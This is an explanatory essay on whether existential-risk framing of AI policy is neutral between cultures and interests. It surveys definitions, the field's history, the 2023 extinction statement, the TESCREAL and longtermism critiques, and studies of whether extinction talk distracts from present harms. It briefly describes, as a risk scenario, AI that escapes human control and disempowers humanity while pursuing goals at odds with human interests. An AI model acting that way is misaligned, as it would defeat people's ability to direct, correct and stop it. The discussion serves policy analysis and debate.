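# Is existential-risk framing of AI neutral between cultures and interests?

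## What existential-risk framing says and why it is offered as common ground

Existential-risk framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) policy chiefly as a matter of preventing human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Many of its supporters also hold a survival-first standard, under which an AI transition must secure human survival and human control (the ability of people to direct, correct and stop AI systems) before anyone weighs other goals. They usually defend this order of priorities as neutral, arguing that a socialist and a libertarian want very different futures but that both futures require humanity to survive.

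Critics from AI ethics, Indigenous scholarship and the Global South (the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) dispute that existential-risk framing is neutral. They argue that it reflects the values of a particular group, draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause, and suits the companies and states that already lead in AI. Much of the disagreement is about what "existential" covers.

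### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. The usual example of how AI could cause it is loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on strategy, describes AI that disempowers humanity while pursuing goals at odds with human interests, with extinction the likely result. The paper treats this as the default outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review for governments, is more guarded, saying that loss of control could end in extinction or a marginal existence for humanity, but need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread beyond anyone's control, and the internet still works. Researchers have so far described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in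 broad strokes".

Existential risk is a wider idea than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives nearly the same definition. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version, quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, is a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord adds that the focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals, the environment or whatever species might succeed our own.

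Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses the difficulties with defining existential catastrophe as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. And it might not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gave way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. The more serious problem is that the definition misses outcomes in which people survive but most of what could have come afterwards is lost. One of Greaves's examples is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, which is also the standard AI case of an existential catastrophe without extinction.

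A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm that humanity might survive. A war between great powers over AI would be an example if the survivors could rebuild. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable" but notes that the word does not mean acceptable or minor. Scholars set different minimum levels of harm, some of them by number of deaths, according to a footnote in *Extinction of the human species*.

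Whether a catastrophe counts as existential therefore depends on what happens afterwards. A war over AI is a global catastrophe if civilisation recovers and an existential one if it never does, and nobody living through the war could be sure which it was.

### How the idea reached AI politics

People in many cultures have told stories about the end of the world. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) points out that humanity survives in nearly all of them, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through an eternal cycle of rebirth. The idea that humans might go extinct from natural causes is recent. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Darwin then placed humans within nature, which implied that they could die out too. Fiction writers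 took up the theme early. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills everyone but the narrator, and by 1863 Samuel Butler was imagining catastrophe from autonomous machines. Nuclear weapons made human extinction a concern for working scientists. In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.

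Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a single field, from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide the research since then into three overlapping "waves". The first wave drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and on a form of utilitarianism that aims to maximize total well-being. These researchers saw the main loss in extinction as the enormous future that would never happen.

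From about 2009 a second wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Its members brought in money, new research centres and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They also moved AI towards the top of the list of risks. Beard and Torres stress that effective altruists did so because few people were working on the problem and extra effort seemed likely to achieve something, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely cause of disaster.

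The third wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers pay more attention to what makes societies vulnerable, and many of them reject the aim of maximising future value. Beard and Torres place themselves in this wave, which may influence how they describe the other two.

This history offers some support to both sides of the dispute about neutrality. Researchers with quite different moral outlooks have found reasons to work on the same dangers, as one would expect if the concern really is shared across outlooks. But Beard and Torres, whose account ends in 2020, thought that longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field and perhaps a clear majority.

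The idea became a serious topic in AI politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and climate. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

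The statement is deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or why extinction would be bad, and it proposes no policy, so people could sign it for unrelated reasons. It is also weaker than the survival-first standard, since "a global priority alongside" others need not come before anything else, and the press release calls it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. The sentence has since been used as a survey question. Pollsters put it to American voters, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, later put it word for word to an audience at Harvard.

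Governments took up the concern five months later in milder language. Twenty-eight countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the European Union. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control", but never mentions extinction. It also lists fairness, bias and privacy among the issues governments must urgently address, and does not rank them below catastrophe.

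AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in 2026 Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, answering a question in Parliament the same day, agreed that AI posed risks and described them as risks to national security.

### The argument for neutrality

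Supporters of the framing differ in how they put the case for common ground, but most versions fit the following pattern.

1. People disagree about what makes a life or a society good, and they will not settle the disagreement soon.
2. Nearly every view of the good life needs living people to carry it out.
3. Nearly every view also needs those people to be able to act on it, which they cannot do if they have permanently lost control of their future to AI.
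4. Extinction or permanent loss of control would therefore defeat nearly all of these views together.
5. So people who hold rival views can agree to prevent both outcomes without first settling anything else.

The blog post *Existential risk as common cause* (technicalities, 2018) gives an unusually explicit version of the second step. Suppose someone thinks that art is the only thing that makes life worth living. Extinction would destroy all experience of art and rule out any more of it, so even this person has a reason to prevent extinction. The same reasoning works for honesty, family, sanctity or fun. The post lists well over a hundred values that could take the place of art, including both communism and property, and both freedom and obedience.

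The word "nearly" allows for exceptions, and the post lists egoists, people who put those close to them ahead of any number of strangers, and people who think that life is bad on the whole. A larger group thinks that morality requires us to honour values rather than promote them. Honouring honesty, for example, means being honest oneself, while promoting it means bringing about more honesty in the world. Kantians, Aristotelians and the followers of some religions tend to favour honouring, and on such a view nobody has a duty to prevent extinction unless it follows from some other duty, such as care for others. Leaving out so many people is a problem for an argument valued for its breadth, although most of them would presumably accept a duty of care that gives them reason to prevent extinction.

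One reader of the post objected that extinction would also end suffering and cruelty, so the same form of argument seems to favour extinction for anyone who cares chiefly about ending those. Technicalities replied that few people make the removal of an evil their primary value. Another reader answered that people may agree more about evils than about goods, and that what matters is how much weight each carries. This seems right, and it means that step 2 depends on logic and also on a judgement most people share, that human life is worth continuing.

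Greaves notes other reasons to deny that early extinction would be very bad, such as the harm humans do to other species. But Greaves suggests that even people who accept these reasons would probably regard permanent totalitarian rule as a catastrophe. The wider concept of existential risk can therefore appeal to some people who don't think extinction would be very bad. However, anyone who uses it has to say what humanity's "potential" is and why losing it matters.

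People can also agree that extinction is bad without agreeing to put its prevention first. Technicalities concedes that the argument shows only that extinction is bad. To put prevention first, a person must also believe that extinction is fairly likely to happen fairly soon and that people can do something about it. Beard and Torres observe that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing extinction, or even allowing it, but that most give that wrong less weight than traditional utilitarians do. Two people may accept all five steps and still disagree about how much present welfare to give up for a small reduction in the risk.

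Campaigners have a more practical version that relies less on moral philosophy. *Keep the Coalition Large*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for people on every side of the arguments over AI art, drone warfare and self-driving cars to join a coalition to ban superintelligence. Its model is the Cold War, when East and West saw each other as terrible threats but treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of danger. They cooperated on a Washington-Moscow hotline and on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) applies similar reasoning to today's AI rivals.

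In this version, each party joins for its own reasons, without having to adopt anyone else's. But allies must keep their other causes separate, since "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity". Someone whose main concern is drone warfare may work on it, but may not make it part of the bargain.

### Where critics attack it

Whether this makes the framing neutral depends on what "neutral" means. A policy has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it do not rest on one disputed view of the good life. It has neutrality of effect if it does not advantage some ways of life over others. The five steps are an argument for neutrality of justification, and critics dispute that the framing has either kind.

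Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. If they are right, someone can accept the five steps as an argument against extinction and still object that the term "existential risk" assumes a disputed view of the good life.

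Critics can accept every step of the argument and still object to what gets attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argues that researchers can reduce the danger by working on pressing, tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority in its own right. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, with one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the harms AI does to marginalised communities. The first text puts safety and survival before building a better future, while the second calls for justice, a redistribution of power, and the right to refuse harmful systems. A comparison of one text from each camp cannot show whether concern about extinction takes money or time from anything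 else, which depends on how scarce political attention is.

Another objection concerns who gains from the framing. Cremer and Kemp charge that the field's approach fits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk. In AI, the suspected beneficiaries are the companies and states already in the lead, and the worry is regulatory capture, which means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. The executives' signatures on the 2023 statement are one reason for the suspicion, though the same people would have signed whether the warning was sincere or self-serving. Because the charge is about the framing's effects, a sound justification for the framing does not answer it.

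Finally, critics ask whose experience defines catastrophe. Beard and Torres describe their own field as overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and centred on a few wealthy universities. They suggest that peoples who suffered colonisation and slavery may find it callous when heirs of the same European traditions offer themselves as saviours of humanity. The problem was already visible in 2002, when Bostrom counted a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover, and added in brackets that it could be terminal for persecuted groups.

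## The charge that longtermist values are built into the definition

Cremer and Kemp were existential-risk researchers when they wrote *Democratising Risk*, one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the other at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They think research on human extinction is overdue, but they object to the most influential way of doing it, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They argue that anyone who adopts its definition of existential risk also adopts its picture of a good future.

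### The techno-utopian approach

The approach rests on three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism.** Going beyond present human biology could mean far longer lives, greater intelligence or existence as digital minds. Bostrom has written that permanently closing off this kind of change might itself be an existential catastrophe.
- **Total utilitarianism.** Only the total of well-being counts, so an extra happy person adds to it, whoever that person is and whenever they live.
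- **Strong longtermism.** In at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future.

Together these beliefs form the argument that technology could make possible an enormous number of very good lives, that morality requires us to maximise the total, and that protecting that future therefore matters more than almost anything we could do for people today. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that few writers match in every detail.

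Each belief is controversial. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians are only some of them. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. Neither survey measured what the general public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that.

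*Calamity Theory*, a critique from the humanities, contrasts Bostrom's transhumanist view of death with that of existentialist philosophers. Bostrom sees mortality as a problem for technology to solve. For the existentialists, people find meaning in lives that are fragile and will end, so a posthuman future without death might not fulfil human potential at all.

### A billion years without progress

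Bostrom revised his 2002 definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new version still covers both extinction and lost potential, but now specifies potential "for desirable future development". Bostrom then lists four ways in which such a catastrophe could happen:

1. Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing.
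3. Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair.
4. Humanity reaches maturity but comes to ruin before it fulfils its potential.

Technological maturity means having close to the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". All four items refer to it, and Cremer and Kemp show why that matters with the example of a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Nobody in this society need be hungry or oppressed. Its lack of progress still places it under the second item, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would.

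A defender could answer that two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as murder and theft are both crimes. That is a fair defense of the definition, but it doesn't help much if one also accepts total utilitarianism. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years. Bostrom's estimate for a future of space settlement and digital minds is 10⁵⁸ lives. Extinction would lose all of these, and the sustainable society would lose all but 10¹⁶ of them. The two losses therefore differ by one part in 10⁴², though few people would consider a billion good years negligible.

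Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without mentioning technology. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" to work out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we need to know what our potential is before we can say what threatens it. They also find techno-utopian values in the way Ord applies the definition. He discusses space settlement at length in *The Precipice* and counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. It is unclear why someone who cares most about freedom or equality should see that as a catastrophe. Bostrom's older definition at least lets readers see its values and reject them.

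The first of these replies seems too strong. Nobody needs a complete theory of human potential to know that a large enough asteroid would destroy it, and Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. The problem arises with futures in which people survive, because somebody has to decide which of those futures count as failures.

### Bostrom's calculation

The same 2013 paper contains a well-known calculation of what reducing existential risk is worth. Bostrom starts with an estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, and puts the expected loss in an existential catastrophe at more than the value of 10¹⁶ human lives. Now suppose that someone reduces the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸:

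10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A change in risk far too small to detect is therefore worth at least 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk by slightly less than one in a million is worth as much as the lives of all eight billion people alive today. A vaccination programme or a law against discriminatory hiring is worth far less, unless it also improves humanity's chances of survival. The gap is even larger if the calculation uses 10⁵⁸ lives.

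The sustainable society in the previous example would also contain about 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom treats the loss of that many lives as an overwhelming reason to prevent an existential catastrophe. Yet a future with all of those lives but no further technology would be an existential catastrophe under the same paper's definition.

The calculation also depends on how long humanity would last after escaping the immediate danger. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such estimates are inflated. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years shows how this could happen. If the same risk returned every century, humanity could expect to last about six centuries. At a billion people per century, that is six billion future lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save about 60 lives in expectation instead of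 100 million. The larger figure requires the risk to fall almost to zero after the present period. That prediction may be right, but people can reasonably doubt it.

### The "illusion of neutrality"

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect society. They accept that almost everyone thinks extinction is bad, so a policy aimed at preventing it can look free of contested values. They call this appearance an "illusion of neutrality".

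The contested values come in when someone compares extinction with other things. An analyst can easily count lives and multiply them by a probability, but has no obvious way to do this with dignity or a right not to suffer discrimination. Leaving the right out of the sum in effect gives it a weight of zero. If the analyst gives it a number, enough future lives will outweigh it, which is what people who believe in rights deny. Loi and colleagues say that the method implicitly gives such views less weight because they are "less mathematically tractable", not because anyone has shown them to be wrong.

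Loi and colleagues have a similar complaint about probabilities. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from expert opinion, since there are no past cases to count, but they look as exact as the odds of a coin toss. Dangers with a long chain of causes may also be overlooked. For example, human rights abuses might weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. They admit that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

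Loi and colleagues' argument works well against Bostrom's calculation but less well against existential-risk framing in general, because they define longtermism only in its strong form, as the view that far-future effects should dominate present concerns. A person who wants to prevent extinction because it would kill their children is not relying on Bostrom's calculation. Loi and colleagues themselves accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world.

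### The TESCREAL debate

The computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres trace these values further back. (Torres also co-wrote, with Beard, the history of the field discussed earlier.) Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements that they regard as a single bundle. Three of them, transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, are described above. Extropianism and cosmism are similar visions of settling space and creating new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and Rationalists belong to a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and make decisions better.

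Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed qualities such as intelligence and tried to control who had children. Gebru and Torres say that similar racist and ableist attitudes are still widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies their thesis to anti-Black racism and argues that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include Black people.

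In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), Torres distinguishes two senses of "existential risk". Most people take the term to mean extinction, which Torres calls the colloquial sense. The "canonical" sense is the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and Torres rejects it as a Western vision of conquering nature and maximising output, drawn up with almost no thought for what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from the future. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI and replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Taken at face value, this answer makes the acceptable death toll depend on whether the survivors could eventually settle space. Torres agrees that we should care about extinction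 in the colloquial sense, but doubts that anyone has given a plausible account of how AI could cause it.

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is among those who object that the acronym TESCREAL groups unlike views together and is used to condemn them for their intellectual ancestry. Hughes and Eli Sennesh responded with the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and were still disputing the term in the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that a critic can always invent a category containing the target and several bad things, so this form of argument could discredit anything.

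Brennan argues in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Gebru and Torres's label groups together people with opposing views on AI. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan allows that the two share assumptions that outsiders may not notice, such as the belief that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan adds that longtermists usually treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. Most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous within decades, and Brennan thinks their real disagreement with Torres is about whether it will.

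The objection to judging an idea by its ancestry seems right as far as the definition is concerned. An idea's history can give us a reason to look for something objectionable in it, but here we can read the definition itself. Bostrom's version is about protecting "intelligent life" and does not mention human beings, and he has described posthuman lives as potentially more valuable than ours. Someone can object to both without taking any view about eugenics.

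### A case that counts only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed reply to this charge in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They agree that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the premise were true, a government ought to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, and voters would not put up with that for long. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments should not base their policy on longtermism and do not need to.

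Their alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. This analysis requires putting a price on reducing the risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Seven million dollars is also the lowest figure in the range the US Department of Transportation uses.

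Shulman and Thornley apply this to a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people out of a population of under nine billion. The table shows their calculation for a 0.1 percentage point cut in that risk over a decade. The last column repeats it for an equal cut in extinction risk.

| Step | Catastrophe killing five billion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one American dies if it happens | 5/9 | 1 |
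| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 | 330,000 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion | $2.31 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion | about $1.17 trillion |
| Part of that value (80%) going to Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | about $940 billion |

The discounting follows the usual practice of giving less weight to later benefits, and 7% is a high rate that makes prevention look worse. The bottom row includes neither future generations nor foreigners.

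Shulman and Thornley then describe a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, so it easily passes the test. If we count only extinction risk and only Americans now alive, the package would have to cut that risk by about 0.043 percentage points to justify its cost.

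The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1 figure. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible to me for pandemics, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise for their package, and nearly all the rest goes on preventing pandemics. The most disputed AI policies, such as a long pause in development, would cost far more than that in lost benefits, and the calculation for this package cannot show whether they are worthwhile.

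Bostrom considers a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point. In the cost-benefit analysis, this saves about three American lives and is worth around $12 million after discounting. In Bostrom's calculation, it saves 100 million lives, which at $7 million each comes to $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Anyone who relies on the first calculation can defend a good deal of spending on prevention without longtermism. But they have to give up the survival-first standard, because cost-benefit analysis gives survival a dollar value and weighs it against other goods.

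The reply also does not fully answer AlgorithmWatch. Cost-benefit analysis, like Bostrom's calculation, leaves out rights and dignity. It also measures benefits by what people are willing to pay, and poorer people can usually pay less, so the same reduction in risk would have a lower value in a poor country than in the United States.

### If "existential" means only extinction

Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. If "existential risk" meant only the risk of human extinction, the billion-year society would no longer count as a catastrophe, since everyone in it survives. Most of the charge about transhumanism would no longer apply either, provided that "human" means *Homo sapiens* and not whatever intelligent beings come after us. The complaint that the definition is Western and techno-utopian would also be much weaker,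 and both Torres and Cremer and Kemp more or less accept this.

A narrower definition would not answer the objection to Bostrom's arithmetic. It would specify which outcome is meant, but people could still disagree about how bad that outcome is, and someone who counts 10¹⁶ unborn people among the victims would reach the same extreme priorities as before. It would not answer AlgorithmWatch's criticism either, since Loi and colleagues had extinction in mind from the start. Whether the framing is neutral would then depend on the reasons its supporters give for ranking extinction above other harms. Gebru and Torres's claims about prejudice in the AGI movement would still have to be judged on their own evidence.

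Narrowing the term creates a problem for supporters of the framing, because it would no longer cover permanent rule by a worldwide dictatorship or a future in which people live on under AI systems they cannot correct or stop. Preventing the second outcome is half the purpose of the survival-first standard. As a compromise, Cremer and Kemp suggest listing the dystopias that most theories of value would reject instead of trying to agree on humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship would probably be on the list. Loss of control to AI is a harder case if the people living under it are healthy and prosperous, because including it then depends on how much human control is worth for its own sake.

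## The charge that present harms are pushed aside

A clear definition of existential risk would not settle how much attention the risk deserves. Critics often say that existential-risk framing distracts people from present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and pollution. This complaint runs together three claims:

- Extinction should not rank above present harms.
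- Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms.
- Developers and officials treat present harms as a matter of "ethics" rather than "safety", which leaves these harms out of the rules that developers have to follow.

Each claim could be true without the others. Newspapers might have room for both subjects even if governments fund the wrong one. A company might spend generously on reducing bias and still leave bias out of the tests a new model must pass before release.

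### Which harms should come first

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on the "problems of today" two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. They wrote that experts had been warning for years about AI risks that were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

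Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American under the headline "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They wanted policy to rest on relevant research, and they dismissed many publications from companies and industry-funded academics as "junk science". One target was a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. That model is several generations old, so their criticism is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

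Some prominent people hold the opposite view, that existential risk matters more than present harms. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent species was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

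Tegmark's remark is true, but it does not show which problems should come first. A heart attack would also make a person's other problems irrelevant, but it does not follow that people should spend all their money on preventing one.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, suggest that people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics disagree partly because they differ on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The safety side generally expects continued progress to produce AI agents that nobody can control. The ethics side generally regards this as very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither.

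Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also describe a difference in values. Safety research tends to be utilitarian and to count the interests of future generations, while ethics research tends to give extra weight to the people who already carry most of society's burdens. Better evidence about the probability of extinction would therefore narrow the dispute without ending it. Someone who gives priority to the worst off may accept that the risk is real and still object to what the paper calls "deferred justice", which means making fairness wait until someone has dealt with a speculative future danger. The wait could be very long, since nobody can say when the risk of extinction will be low enough.

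In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends taking extinction seriously by citing the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about launching in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial flying has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. Price takes that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could destroy the species.

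In an essay for Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence. Richards and colleagues point out that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could wipe us out, because other problems are more pressing. Price replies that the comparison fails because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

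If those experts are even roughly right, Price has a good argument against ignoring extinction, but not for putting it first. Price recommends working on both kinds of risk, which is a weaker position than the survival-first standard.

### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

The claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms became common in the summer of 2023, after the extinction statement. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk encouraged an AI race between nations and let executives and technologists dominate the conversation. It concluded, in a line Price quotes, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

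That June, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, described extinction as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. She told Context that meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm". According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Timnit Gebru, speaking at a digital rights conference the same month, called the extinction story a diversion used by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

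The claim returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But if that opposition was growing after more than three years of extinction warnings, the warnings had not stopped people from noticing present harms. Lennard's suspicion is mainly about the executives' motives, which the next section examines.

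Few of these critics explain how the distraction would work, but Richards and colleagues do. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and funders also have to choose among topics. People take cues from one another about what matters, so a dramatic subject can hold a whole society's attention. Rules designed for superintelligence may also be poorly suited to present problems. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

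Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in formal premises and find gaps in it. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at about the same time. Even if fear of extinction had attracted some of the money, part of it could have funded work on present harms. These objections are fair, though one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute. The objections show that the critics have not proved their case, but distraction may still have occurred.

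### What happens to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, a second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

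In February, people who read extinction news rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than the control group did, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. If the news had distracted them from those harms, their rating should have been lower. In June the difference was 0.12 points, too small to be statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Extinction news also made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. In June, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

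The one result that supports the distraction claim comes from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (P = 0.051). In June, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant.

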